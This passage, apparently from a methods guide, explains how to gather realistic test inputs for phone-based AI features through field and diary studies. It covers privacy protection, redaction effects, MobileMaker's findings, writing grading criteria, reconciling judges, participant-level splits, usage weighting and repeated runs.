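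Researchers' checks after collection can miss private data. Yang and colleagues told participants not to upload private data and then looked through the records themselves. They also had a model check the first and last screenshots of each record, but records averaged about 11 steps, so the model did not check most of the screens. Tang and colleagues had a model screen every image, let volunteers decide whether to keep, blur or delete the ones it passed, and then searched for patterns such as phone numbers. Testers who copy this procedure should run the model on the participant's own device, because sending a screenshot to a cloud service for checking already discloses it.

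Software can also help participants edit what they submit. In *Disclose with Care* (2026), a chatbot interviewed 188 people on a sensitive topic, and some of them could edit the transcript before submitting it. Those who edited with AI help disclosed fewer personal details, and the quality of the data did not drop. That quality was judged for interview data, though, and a test input may depend on wording that an interview can do without.

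Tang and colleagues promised to delete all of a volunteer's data within seven days of withdrawal. This is harder to promise for test cases because developers copy them into several places. Each record needs an identifier that stays with every copy so the team can find and delete them all.

The strongest protection is to keep only derived categories, as the Android module does. An earlier version of the work, *Putting Language into Context Using Smartphone-Based Keyboard Logging* (Bemmann, Koch and colleagues, 2024), gives the example of Instagram, where only 4,693 of the 38,075 texts participants typed were posts or comments. A researcher studying public language could discard the rest before it left the phone.

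### What language models can infer from a phone

Participants who agree to share photos may not realise how much a language model can infer from them. To find out, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) built an app called PRIVA-SEE, described in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*. In their study, 465 people in the United States gave the app access to their contacts, calendar, current location and ten photos. Two openly available Llama models then inferred details about matters such as health, politics and relationships, and the app showed each participant five of these inferences.

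Participants rated 48.8% of these inferences as accurate and another 16.7% as somewhat accurate. One inference correctly identified a participant's attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and the medication for it. Some inferences concerned people who had not consented, with 9.6% about family or relationships and 2.2% about a child.

These rates don't apply to an ordinary photo of a fridge. The app favoured photos likely to be sensitive, including any in folders with names like "private", and the system picked out the inferences that seemed most sensitive, specific and accurate. Some inferences were also vague enough to fit many people, such as that the person was a suburban homeowner with a moderate to high income. But the analysis used models from 2024 and took less than three minutes per person, so current models could probably infer more.

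Radway and colleagues asked participants before and after how comfortable they would be sharing each kind of data with a social media company. Comfort fell for all four kinds, most for photos. Afterwards, 52% said they would change how they grant permissions and 28% said they would not. Accuracy alone doesn't seem to explain their discomfort, since they were somewhat or very comfortable with 66% of the accurate inferences but only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. When an accurate inference made them uncomfortable, they usually said the subject was private.

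EMA researchers should explain these risks at enrolment and expect to receive fewer photos as a result. About half of the people eligible for the PRIVA-SEE study never joined, despite careful explanations and a $15 payment. Radway and colleagues deleted the raw data once they had the inferences. Testers need to keep the raw input, but they can delete any contacts, calendar entries and locations that the feature didn't use.

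### How privacy protection changes the test set

Placeholders can contain names, as in "Reply to John Smith", so Bemmann and colleagues removed every placeholder that occurred with only one participant. This is a sensible way to protect privacy, but applying the same rule to inputs would discard the rarest ones, which may be the ones the developers hadn't thought of.

Participants' own choices also skew the set. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), the 237 people who donated their chat histories had used chatbots longer, disclosed more about themselves and were more often single than those who declined. The same person may share one input and withhold another. Students in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) tended to give a chatbot sensitive details if they thought it needed them, but also considered how sensitive the details were and how much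 effort hiding them took. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their filtering may have biased ProAgentBench towards less sensitive work.

When people withhold some inputs, the measured failure rate is distorted only if the model fails on those inputs more or less often than on the ones people share. There is some reason to think it fails on them more often. Romantic relationships were the hardest topic for 10 of the 11 models in *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence, and people are likely to hold back on that topic. But the paper notes that the topic may have been harder for the models because participants were guarded.

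Redaction alters the inputs that do arrive, which can hide a failure or create one. Suppose a feature drafts a reply to a woman called Summer and the model mistakes her name for the season. Changing the name to Anna hides the failure, while replacing it with a blank marker may produce a draft that greets the marker, an error no real user would have seen. Cropping a photo to remove a bystander could also remove the glare that made the fridge hard to read.

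*On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) found that anonymising inputs generally made models perform worse, and that their performance collapsed on a benchmark that relied on retrieving facts. However, most models did better on TruthfulQA, which tests truthfulness. Reversible methods, such as replacing names with pseudonyms, harmed performance less than deleting the names.

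Other results differ on how much redaction matters. In *LLM-Redactor* (2026), a model judge preferred the answer to the unredacted prompt 75% to 80% of the time, though each comparison used at most 50 prompts and the models were small. *Redakto* (2026) found that redacted legal and medical texts were about as useful as the originals for the tasks it tested. The tasks may explain the difference, since a model can summarise a contract without the parties' names but may need a name to answer a question about a particular person.

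### Estimating what the test set has lost

To check how redaction affects the results, the tester can run the feature on both the original and redacted versions of an input before deleting the original. *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) uses such pairs to compare the quality of responses. Testers should compare failures input by input, because similar totals don't show whether the same inputs failed. Suppose the feature fails on 12 of 100 original inputs and on 11 of the redacted versions. If only seven inputs fail in both versions, redaction has removed five real failures and created four false ones. The tester should also run the originals twice to see how many of those differences would appear without redaction. All of this has to happen on the phone or on a secure machine that the participant has agreed to.

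To account for inputs that participants withhold, the phone can count every use by broad category and send only the counts, if participants consent. For example, participants might take 250 photos for a recipe feature, and software on the phone might find other people in 50 of them (these numbers are also invented).

| Photos | Taken | Shared | Failures among those shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without other people | 200 | 180 | 9 (5%) |
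| With other people | 50 | 15 | 3 (20%) |
| All | 250 | 195 | 12 (6.2%) |

If the tester applies each category's failure rate to all the photos taken, the estimate is 10 failures among the 200 and 10 among the 50. The total is 20 in 250, or 8%, compared with 6.2% in the shared set.

The correction assumes that withheld photos fail as often as shared ones in the same category. Without that assumption, the 55 withheld photos could contain from 0 to 55 failures, so the true rate lies somewhere between 4.8% and 26.8%. The tester can narrow the range by asking participants for a one-tap verdict on every use, including those they won't share. For those, only the verdict leaves the phone. Users do misjudge outputs, as the person with the outdated workplace policy did, but a large difference between their verdicts on shared and withheld photos would still suggest that the assumption is wrong.

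*The Rise of AI Companions* used a Heckman selection model, which estimates how likely each person is to donate data and corrects the later results accordingly. The model requires some information about the people who declined. It works best with a variable that affects whether people donate but not whether the feature fails, such as random variation in the wording of the request.

If participants share none of the 50 photos with other people in them, the tester has no failure rate for that category. The tester could ask a participant to photograph the same fridge again after the visitors have left, and label the new photo as staged. But the staged photo may be better lit and taken with a steadier hand than the original.

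## How testers come upon inputs that developers did not plan for

Many inputs in a field study will probably resemble ones the developers already had. The best account of how testers come upon the others is in *In Situ AI Prototyping* (Petridis, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which describes a short field test at Google DeepMind. The test compared what people noticed when they tried a feature on a phone while walking around with what they noticed at a desk.

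### The MobileMaker study

The researchers built MobileMaker, a tool for making rough working prototypes of phone features. A designer builds a prototype from inputs (such as a text box or the phone's camera), a button that runs the model, and outputs, each with an editable prompt. The designer can also describe the idea in a sentence and have a language model assemble the parts. Testers open the prototype from a link, and it fills the phone's screen like an ordinary app. Each time they run it, MobileMaker saves the input, the output and their feedback for the designer to review. Testers can also change the prototype by typing a request such as "add a dropdown for music genre", try the new version immediately and send it to the designer.

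Two professional designers came up with the prototypes for the study. Img2Playlist makes a playlist from a photo, and Img2VideoIdeas suggests videos for the user to film. The 16 testers worked at a large technology company, in jobs including design, engineering, product management and user research. Each spent 25 minutes with one prototype on a phone, in and around the office, and 25 minutes with the other at a desk, thinking aloud throughout. The researchers varied the order of the sessions and which prototype testers used in each setting.

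At the desk, testers first clicked through a mock-up of the app. They then searched the web for images and tried them in an editor containing the app's prompt. Designers had told the researchers that their teams usually get early feedback this way.

Afterwards the testers rated both set-ups out of 7. For giving an authentic experience of the app, MobileMaker averaged 5.88 and the desk set-up 3.31. For enjoyment, the averages were 6.12 and 4.75. MobileMaker also scored higher on how easily testers came up with feedback, how well they could communicate the changes they wanted and how actionable their feedback was, but those differences were not statistically significant.

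The ratings are weak evidence for collecting test inputs in the field. Desk testers never had a working app, and a working app would probably have felt more authentic at a desk too. The photos are more informative than the ratings, which describe how the testers felt and could have been raised by a pleasant walk even if none of the photos were useful.

### What the testers photographed

One tester photographed a cherry blossom from a distance, off-centre and with other objects in the scene. The app surprised the tester by producing a general playlist about New York. People taking photos with a phone often can't get closer or clear the view, so the thing they care about may take up a small part of the picture. A developer looking for a photo to match "cherry blossom" on a list of test inputs will almost certainly pick one in which the blossom is easy to see.

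Another tester saw a picture of a dog on a colleague's desk, with the word "Brandy" near its border, and wondered whether the model would read the word. The first song on the playlist was "Brandy (You're a Fine Girl)" by Looking Glass. Photos often include unintended text from packaging, posters and other people's screens. The tester doubted that an image search would have turned up a photo like this. The model handled it well, so adding the photo to a test set would cover a new type of input but would not reveal a failure.

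A third tester photographed a carton of milk, hoping for a playlist with a "coffee shop vibe", and got songs with titles related to milk, such as Prince's "Cream". That output is hard to call wrong, because a relevant playlist might match the object in the picture or the mood of the scene, and the prototype didn't specify which. The distinction matters little for an album cover, since both readings lead to similar music. The milk carton showed that the designers needed a clearer criterion, and a tester who ran into this ambiguity added a menu for choosing between "vibe" and "object".

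In another case, two coworkers were playing a relaxed game of pool after lunch, and the model interpreted the scene as competitive. The tester knew better from being in the room, but someone grading the output later would have had only the photo and might well have accepted it. Another tester, who was indoors, wished the model could account for the rain outside the window.

The setting also affected what testers wanted from the output. One tester changed Img2VideoIdeas to write a full script for each idea, then found that a script was too much to read on the go. The tester said they would probably have asked for the same feature at a desk without realising this problem. Another tester, using a phone, expected ideas for short TikTok-style clips, while one at a desk suspected that using a desktop had made them assume the app was for people who make longer videos. A criterion that a developer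 writes at a desk may therefore be wrong for phone use, even if the test input is realistic.

### Why an image search produces fewer surprises

At the desk, one tester searched for "John Legend", chose one of the singer's album covers, expected songs from that album and mostly got them. The tester remarked that anyone who searches already has an intention, so there is no randomness. Petridis and colleagues suggest that search results are less likely to expose a mismatch between user and model because they are closely linked to what the tester typed.

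A search engine ranks images by how well they fit those words. The top results usually show one recognisable thing, so they are easy to interpret and the tester already knows what answer to expect. To find something like the distant cherry blossom, the tester would have to think of the problem first and search for a bad photo of one. Invented text probably has the same weakness. A developer who makes up an email to test a reply-drafting feature starts from what the email is about, while a real email may cover two unrelated matters and mention the urgent one last.

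Collecting inputs with a camera has its own bias, because testers can only photograph what is nearby. The testers stayed inside or next to their office buildings and couldn't always reach the most typical inputs for the playlist app, such as a coffee shop or a drive to work. Their photos included hairspray and blank walls. The tester who photographed "Brandy" was curious about the model and had no particular need for music. Some of these inputs may reflect having 25 minutes to fill in an office more than they reflect daily life, and real users may rarely send anything like them. The testers were also technology employees, who may know better than most people what could confuse a model. Facilitators accompanied them as well.

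Petridis and colleagues did not count the edge cases or failures in either condition. Their study shows how unplanned inputs can arise, but not how many more a tester would find by walking around for an hour than by searching for an hour.

It is also weak evidence of how often current models fail, since newer models have replaced the ones it used. A current model may well find the blossom in a cluttered photo. The milk carton and the pool game are less likely to become easy, because even a very good model can't infer from one photo which of two reasonable playlists the user wants, or what happened in the room before the user took it. Developers could add a follow-up question or have the app attach more context, but they would first have to know that something was missing.

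Being able to revise the prototype also affected the feedback. With MobileMaker, testers concentrated on changes they could try at once, such as a new menu, while at the desk they suggested broader ideas, such as building the video app into existing social media platforms. A team that mainly wants test inputs should probably switch the revision tool off or save it for the end, since testers who are perfecting a menu may stop looking for new things to photograph.

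The two designers still found the revisions useful, particularly alongside the inputs that led to them. A request to make playlists from video puzzled them until they saw that the tester had sent a series of photos of a game room. They guessed that the tester wanted to capture the movement and atmosphere. They also asked to see more of testers' reasoning in future. Asking testers about their goals would provide this.

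### What more days would add

MobileMaker's testers each had one session in the field, whereas an EMA study would return to the same people over days or weeks. Suppose someone cooks with guests in the kitchen on one day in ten. If the days are independent, a study that follows this person for 14 days has a 77% chance of including at least one such day (1 − 0.9^14). Following 16 similar people for one day each would give a similar chance, 81%. But 16 people who each walk around an office for 25 minutes have no chance of cooking with guests, and recruiting more of them wouldn't help.

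A longer study also gives the novelty time to wear off. Testers with a new app and a facilitator beside them tend to try things out. By the second week, they are likely to send mostly requests they need answered, including routine ones they have sent several times before. These repeats matter for estimating how often each type of input occurs.

*Investigating Context-Aware Collaborative Text Entry on Smartphones using Large Language Models* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer field study of this kind, though it was not EMA. For seven days, 36 people used a phone assistant that suggests what to type. They held down a button when they wanted help, and the assistant based its suggestions on the screen's contents, the time, the location, the calendar and other context. The researchers set no scenarios or tasks, and participants used the assistant mainly for messages to other people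 and for services. They accepted the suggested text in 82.36% of cases and usually adjusted it in the rest. Information from the screen was needed throughout, but location, time or calendar helped only in some cases, which one session in one building could easily have missed.

Participants pressed the button only when they thought the assistant might help, and they could accept text that was just good enough, so the 82.36% is not a success rate for everything they typed.

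Photos that developers might treat as edge cases are normal for some users. In *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation*, Gonzalez Penuela, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app that uses a model to describe their photos. They collected 553 diary entries in two weeks, about two per person per day. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), a later report on this work, notes that blurry and dark photos are common among such users. In the same team's earlier diary study, which used older models, only 101 of 316 descriptions got full marks for accuracy, meaning they matched how a person would describe the scene.

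In the first 60 entries that Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues analysed from the newer study, participants rated the descriptions 3.75 out of 5 for trustworthiness and 4.15 for satisfaction. These ratings measure something different, so we can't tell from them how much the models had improved. Someone who can't see a photo may also be satisfied with a description that is wrong. This kind of diary is a good way to collect realistic photos, but a sighted person still has to check the descriptions.

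### Requests that never reach a log

Production logs contain only what people sent, and people don't always try to find out what they want to know. In *A Diary Study of Mobile Information Needs*, Sohn, Li and colleagues (2007) asked 20 people to spend two weeks recording every piece of information they needed while away from home or work. The researchers considered experience sampling but thought they would have to interrupt people too often to catch each need. Instead, participants received five reminders a day and sent a short text message whenever a need arose. That night, they answered six questions about each need on a website.

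The participants recorded 421 needs. They dealt with 45% at once and never dealt with 30%. Of the needs they never dealt with, 35% weren't important enough, which was the most common reason, and another 23% were dropped for lack of internet access. Internet access is much less of a problem now than in 2007, but people still run out of time, drive, sit in meetings, and don't always know how to find something out. One participant wanted to know whether the airport car park took credit cards. Even the five people who had internet on their phones dealt with only 58% of their needs at once.

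The participant's circumstances, such as the place, the activity or a conversation, prompted 72% of the needs, which may be part of why developers find such requests hard to invent at a desk. The largest category was trivia, such as what Bob Marley died of. These questions often came up in conversation, and participants often dropped them when the conversation moved on, so a log of search queries would contain few of them.

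Diaries also have gaps. Sohn and colleagues suspected that some needs, such as checking the weather, were so predictable or easy to meet that people didn't think to record them. Logs are better for those needs. Requests sent at random times can also fill some of the gaps. *A large-scale study of daily information needs captured in situ* (Church, Cherubini and Oliver, 2014) combined experience sampling with text messages and a web diary over three months, with more than 100 people.

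To turn a need into a test input, the tester has to know what the person would have typed or photographed. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) had ten frequent users of language models in South Korea, mostly students, give them up for four working days. Whenever participants felt the urge to use a model, they opened a web diary, where the first question was what prompt they were trying to enter. Other questions covered the situation, how difficult the task was and how they would manage without the model. A team could use the same form to collect inputs for a feature it hasn't built yet, without needing a person behind the scenes to play the part of the model.

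The form has some drawbacks. The ten participants had to make at least five entries a day for four days, and they made 200 in total, which is exactly the minimum. They seem to have stopped once they reached it, or made some entries just to reach it. Seven of them normally used a language model 16 or more times a day, so the diaries probably contain a small part of what they would have asked. A prompt that gets no answer has no follow-up, and people may write it less carefully than one they plan to send.

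Oh and colleagues did not run the prompts on a model and used the diaries mainly as background to interviews, so the study provides no failure rate. The interviews do show what happened to some requests. One participant stopped asking for help with English emails to a professor and decided the emails didn't have to be perfect. Another gave up tasks such as organising information. The abandoned tasks are among the most interesting to a tester because the person had no other method they considered worth the effort.

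These participants knew well what to ask a language model for. People with less experience may leave out what a developer would consider the main point. In *Helping the Helper* (2026), a diary study lasting up to eight weeks, older adults sent researchers their real questions about mobile devices. The paper gives the example of someone who was trying to watch a cooking video on YouTube but couldn't understand what the people in it were saying. The answer could be captions, a translation or more volume. A developer writing a test case about captions would probably have mentioned them. Participants sent only about one question a week on average, so a two-week study with 40 people would collect about 80 questions at that rate.

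### Where people are willing to speak

The setting can also stop people from using a feature. In *Rambler in the Wild*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 12 academic and creative writers to use Rambler, a dictation tool that tidies and reorganises speech with a language model, on their own devices for up to ten days. In discussions beforehand, people had imagined dictating while walking, in a park or in bed. In practice, the writers worked mostly at a desk or in bed, and rarely outdoors. They did 56.8% of the writing tasks on a phone, so they weren't usually out when they used one. The researchers attribute the preference for quiet places to noise and distraction.

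In an earlier laboratory study of the same tool, participants chose from topics that the experimenter supplied and had about an hour. In daily life, the writers dictated diaries, a letter to a boyfriend, screenplays and feedback for a student. They finished 42% of the tasks in one session and spread the rest over several. Test recordings modeled on the laboratory study would miss drafts that a person abandons in the evening and picks up the next day. Participants had also imagined dictating in parks more often than they did, so a test set based on their expectations would include too many recordings from parks.

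However, developers should still test with street noise, even though few people dictated in the street. Others may not have wanted to, or may have expected the transcription to fail, and the recordings aren't enough to tell which. Each participant also had to complete three pieces of at least 500 words, which would discourage the quick notes that people might dictate on a walk. Asking participants each evening whether they had wanted to dictate somewhere but didn't would help to separate these explanations.

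### What to tell testers

Without any guidance, testers may use a feature the same way every day. If researchers ask them to find problems, they will probably start attacking it, which is a red team's job. *Say It My Way* (2026) offers a useful middle course. In this ten-day diary study, blind people used Be My AI, an app that describes photos. The researchers lightly structured the first three days to help participants get comfortable and explore different contexts. For the remaining week, they asked participants only to complete at least 25 interactions and experiment with ways of guiding the app. Each time, participants noted their goal, how familiar the surroundings were and whether they were short of time.

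A test of ordinary use could copy the three structured days but should drop the quota and the experimenting. The 200 entries in the withdrawal study suggest that quotas cause a problem, which Sohn and colleagues avoided by paying participants $3 for each day they visited the website and nothing for individual entries.

Suggestions for variety should name occasions and leave the difficulties to chance. "Try the app when you're in a hurry" lets the person's own kitchen supply the bad light or the missing ingredient. "Send a dark photo" produces an input that the researchers designed and the participant merely photographed. For a recipe feature, the instructions might read:

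> Use the app whenever you want help deciding what to cook. Send the first photo you take, even if it's blurred, and write the way you normally would. Please don't tidy the fridge or make up a problem for the app. During the first three days, try it once when you're in a hurry and once outside your own kitchen, if you get the chance. If you send something just to see what happens, tick "only curious". Each evening, note anything you thought of asking but didn't, and why.

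The "only curious" box lets the tester keep inputs like the "Brandy" photo, which may reveal failures, while leaving them out of any estimate of how often failures occur in normal use. For the evening question, the tester could borrow answer options from the questionnaire in *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026). Users report whether there was anything they wanted different but never told the system, and the reasons they can choose include not knowing how to say it, not thinking it worth the effort and not believing the system could do it. For example, a participant who thought the app couldn't read a handwritten shopping list has identified an input the log would never contain. The tester can ask for a photo of the list and run it through the app.

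None of these studies compared one set of instructions with another. A team could do so by leaving out the suggestion about hurrying and other kitchens for a random half of its participants. If the suggestion works, the participants who receive it should send more types of input but tick "only curious" no more often. The tester should label everything that participants send during those three days, because the suggestion will make hurried cooking look more common than it is.

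## Turning field records into test cases

To turn a field record into a test case, someone has to decide what a good output would have been, in terms that judges can also apply to next year's model. In the invented spinach record from the recipe study, for example, the participant wanted to use up the spinach, preferably with eggs. They photographed the fridge in poor light and typed "something quick with the spinach?" The feature suggested a baked dish that takes 45 minutes, and the participant complained that they had no oven.

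### Duplicates, context and input types

The tester first removes duplicates. Suppose the participant sent the same photo three times that evening, with different words each time. The tester keeps the first attempt, because it shows how the person asked before adapting to the feature, and records that there were three attempts. Requests from two people for the same thing are not duplicates, and neither are identical photos sent with different goals.

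Next, the tester restores the context. The feature should get exactly the information it had that night, including a saved vegetarian setting. The judge also needs to know the participant's goal.

Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, measured how much such details affect grading. They showed human judges pairs of answers to questions such as "Is coffee good for you?", with or without details such as whether the person asking had high blood pressure. When neither the models nor the judges had the details, the judges preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 49% to 40%. When both had them, the judges preferred GPT-4o by 53% to 33%. When only the judges had them, Gemini stayed ahead. Agreement between judges rose by 3 to 9 percentage points with context, though only one of the six increases was statistically significant. The models are old, and language models,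 including GPT-4o, generated the details. Still, the reversal shows that a tester has to decide which context to give the model and which to give the judges. Adding the participant's goal to the prompt, for example, would make the test easier than real use.

The tester then assigns the case to an input type, which will matter for counting coverage. The spinach record belongs with requests to use up an ingredient that is hard to identify in the photo.

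### Why a criterion is hard to write

Storing the recorded output as the correct answer preserves its mistakes. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) describes the same problem in ordinary software. The researchers put faults into code changes, had language models write tests for those changes and accepted the tests unchecked. The tests enforced 8.4% to 16.9% of the faults, so fixing one of these later would make a test fail. Similarly, if the reference answer were the baked dish, a judge might mark down a better recipe.

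User ratings are not much better as a criterion. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) asked 26 college students to use ChatGPT as usual for two weeks and report conversations through a browser extension. Each report included the transcript, a satisfaction rating, a note on how the conversation had gone and, optionally, its purpose. The students sent 206 reports, and the researchers analysed the 194 that had usable transcripts. Mean satisfaction was 4.19 out of 5, but two researchers who read the transcripts alongside the students' notes found a failure in 45 conversations, or about 23%.

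| Failure | Conversations | Mean rating | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreted the request | 15 | 2.80 | Did not recognise a quoted passage as a quotation |
| Unspecified dissatisfaction | 11 | 3.18 | The writing "still sounded very AI" |
| Repeated attempts without a usable result | 10 | 2.60 | Gave new commands instead of adjusting the old ones |
| Factual error | 7 | 3.57 | Invented sources for a reference list |
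| Refusal or missing capability | 1 | 4.00 | Could not solve a problem within Google Docs |
| Missing or inadequate sources | 1 | 4.00 | Only 4 of 25 sources were useful |

One student sent 16 follow-up messages, rated the conversation 4 and noted that the answers were wrong about 10% of the time. The conversation looked like a success from the transcript and rating alone. Eleven failures are hard to turn into test cases because participants didn't explain what was wrong, even in their notes. A tester should ask participants about low ratings within a day or so, while they still remember the reason.

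Conversations with at least one follow-up message failed 30.0% of the time, compared with 12.0% of those without. People ask again when the first answer is bad, and some tasks, such as debugging code, tend to take several turns, so the follow-ups probably didn't cause the failures. A follow-up is a good reason to read a conversation closely, but it can't be the criterion for failure because many conversations with follow-ups succeed.

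These rates cover only the conversations that students chose to submit, and the researchers had asked for ones worth reflecting on. The researchers also counted a failure only when a student's note or rating signalled that the student had not achieved their goal. A student who believed an invented fact would have reported a success, so the seven factual errors are probably an undercount. Someone other than the user should therefore check at least a random sample of the outputs that users liked.

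### Writing the criterion

Criteria for judging answers vary with who or what writes them. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, asked ten experts, ten lay users and five language models to write criteria for answers about nutrition and mathematics teaching. One dietitian wanted recommended cereals to contain less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar. Lay users cared more about cost, plain language and layout, while the models' criteria mostly restated the request.

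All three groups wrote criteria before seeing any answers, then revised them based on what the answers contained. Revising criteria this way helps people notice errors, but they may overlook something that every answer leaves out. A tester should therefore write a first draft of the criteria from the participant's goal before reading the output.

The draft criterion will still change as the tester grades outputs. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls this "criteria drift" and warns that people may need to revise their criteria again whenever the outputs change. The tester should number each version of a criterion and regrade earlier outputs under the new one. Otherwise, an apparent improvement may only reflect a more lenient criterion.

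The draft for the spinach record requires a recipe with spinach as a main ingredient, a short cooking time and no meat or fish. The participant explains that "quick" meant half an hour. The recipe also shouldn't need fresh ingredients that aren't in the photo.

The oven is harder to handle because the input didn't show that the participant lacked one. A fair criterion requires only what a capable cook could do with the same photo, words and settings. The baked dish fails because it takes 45 minutes, and the tester records the missing oven as a need the feature couldn't have known about. The team might then add a setting for kitchen equipment, which would help this participant more than a better model would.

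### Judges who disagree

Users, experts and developers can each judge things that the others can't. Ng, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) used all three groups in *COACH meets QUORUM* to evaluate a Dutch diary app for people living with the effects of cancer. A language model answers users' questions about their diaries and adds advice from a vetted website. Nineteen users of the app rated advice about their own diaries, six cancer information specialists rated 50 answers, and two developers checked individual statements in ten answers.

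The users rated the advice an average of 3.90 out of 5 for how well it fitted their situation, and the experts rated it 4.02 for correctness. But the developers found that only 79% of the claims about a user's diary were consistent with it. They also couldn't trace 22% of the pieces of advice to the website, or 11% if they didn't count harmless additions, such as naming nuts as a protein-rich food.

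The experts didn't see the diaries, for privacy reasons, so they couldn't have caught the diary errors. The users could have, but they may not have checked. Ng and colleagues sensibly report each group's results separately, because a single average would have hidden the errors. However, each group judged a different sample of answers, so we can't tell whether users liked the same answers that the developers found wrong. In a test set, all three groups should judge the same outputs.

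When judges disagree, the tester should first find out what the disagreement is about:

- **Facts.** The judge with the evidence decides. If the diary shows that someone slept badly, the answer can't claim the opposite, however much the user liked it.
- **Wording of the criterion.** The two developers often disagreed over claims containing words like "often" or "few", even though they had a list of definitions, and they settled these cases by discussion. The tester should write the outcome into the criterion.
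- **The user's goal.** The user usually decides. The app advised one person to seek help from friends and family, though socialising tired them. An expert could reasonably have approved that advice.
- **Taste.** On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the experts' agreement was 0.60 for correctness but only 0.15 for tone. Unless the company has a rule about tone, it's better to record the different opinions than to make tone a condition for passing.

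Experts can also speak for users who aren't in the study. In 22 remarks, the experts said that the advice was not in basic Dutch, although the users indicated that it was easy to follow. Ng and colleagues suspect that their users were better educated than the wider population of patients. A tester who always sided with the participants would have missed that the advice might be too hard for other patients.

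For the spinach record, the participant can say whether the recipe met their goal, an experienced cook can check the cooking time, and a developer can compare the ingredients with the photo and the vegetarian setting.

### Splitting by participant and weighting by use

Developers need some cases to work on and others, called held-out cases, to check whether their changes help with inputs they haven't seen. The tester should assign whole participants to one group or the other, because one person's inputs resemble each other. If developers adjust the feature to the lighting in someone's kitchen, it will also do better on that person's held-out photos, and the score will exaggerate the improvement.

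Splitting the inputs at random does not prevent this. If a participant sends 12 inputs and the tester holds out a quarter of all inputs at random, there is a 97% chance that both groups will contain some of that participant's inputs. People who share a kitchen should also go in the same group. The tester should make the split before developers see any cases, even if judges grade both groups together.

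Each case also needs a usage weight, the share of real use it represents. In a random sample of 100 questions to the diary app, 41 were "What is going well and what can be improved?" Suppose a test set contained this question and nine others, and the feature failed only on this one. The unweighted failure rate would be 10%, but the feature would be failing on 41% of real questions. The weights should come from randomly timed requests or from counts on the phone, because the number of cases in the set partly reflects what the tester chose to keep. The weights also need updating. The diary app suggests popular topics to users, for example, so a new menu of topics could change the 41% figure.

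### Repeated runs and close variants

A feature may handle an input correctly once and fail the next time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture, but not the logic of the task.

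Kelly and colleagues ran every question six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They then calculated how often each model would answer all four questions in a family correctly every time if each question were run four times. The same five models averaged 86%.

Consistency is a harder test than single-run accuracy. If a model answers a question correctly on five of six runs, its single-run score is 83%. But only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four of those runs leave out the mistake, so the chance that all four are correct is 33%.

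Some drop is inevitable when all 16 answers have to be right. If mistakes occurred at random on 3% of runs, only 61% of families would pass. The best models did better than that because their mistakes were concentrated on a few questions. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three questions caused few mistakes. A tester who ran only one of those three would probably have concluded that the models could do the task.

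Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development, and most of the pictures were AI-generated, so the 86% does not estimate reliability in everyday use. A tester can still borrow the method. The spinach case already has two variants, since the participant reworded the request twice, and the tester can write a third that asks for something quick with "those green leaves".

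Variants need careful checking. In a late review, Kelly and colleagues discarded 115 of 251 families for problems such as ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers and variants that changed the task. The tester should also label invented variants and leave them out of estimates of how often the feature fails in use. Those estimates should average repeated runs of the original input, because a user normally gets one answer at a time.

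The finished test case might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Given to the feature | Original photo, "something quick with the spinach?", vegetarian setting |
| Also given to the judge | The participant's goal and comment, and a list of what was in the fridge |
| Input type | Use up an ingredient that is hard to see in the photo |
| Passes if | Spinach is a main ingredient; the dish takes 30 minutes or less; it contains no meat or fish; it needs no other fresh ingredient that isn't in the photo |
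| Recorded but not scored | Whether it uses eggs; whether it needs an oven |
| Original output | Failed: took 45 minutes |
| Runs | Five of the original and five of each variant |
| Group | Held-out |
| Weight | 1.5% (the type makes up 6% of use and has four cases) |
| Versions | Second version of the criterion; model, prompt and settings at the time |

### From a failed case to a repair

A team can have a good test set and still not know what to fix. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, and 17 had trouble turning their results into improvements. Some results were too vague. One team learned that a young Black woman found its chatbot patronising, but not whether to change the prompt, the persona or the length of the replies. Other results were specific but hard to trace to a cause. One practitioner asked what the team would do if the product scored 0.5 for groundedness,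 a measure of how well the customer's documents supported its answers. The best answer the practitioner got was that the team would monitor trends, and nobody would say whether a bad score meant pulling the product.

Van der Maden and colleagues recommend planning the evaluation while designing the product, keeping a shared log of what the team learns, and changing one thing at a time. For each component, a team can write down the most likely failure, how they would notice it, and what they could adjust.

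Stored field inputs make it easier to change one thing at a time. If the feature overlooks the spinach in a similar case, a developer can replace the photo with a typed list of what it shows. If the feature then passes, the problem is probably in how it reads the photo. In the original spinach case, the feature found the spinach but ignored "quick", so the prompt is a better place to start. Because that case is held out, the developer should work on similar cases from other participants and use the original only to check the repair. Changing one thing at a time can still miss faults caused by a combination of components, a problem one of the practitioners had run into.

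After each repair, the team needs to rerun the whole set, because a prompt edited to emphasize speed may produce worse recipes for a slow Sunday lunch. *CASPER* (2026) lists other changes that call for a rerun, including a different model, new settings, and changes to external tools or filters. It describes a common approach in which the team divides the cases into slices and fails the run if any slice scores below a threshold, such as the previous version's score.

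That rule keeps an average from hiding worse results for small groups of users, but it also raises false alarms. If chance alone lowers each slice's score a quarter of the time and the slices vary independently, at least one of eight slices will look worse in 90% of runs. The team should repeat the runs for that slice before looking for a cause.

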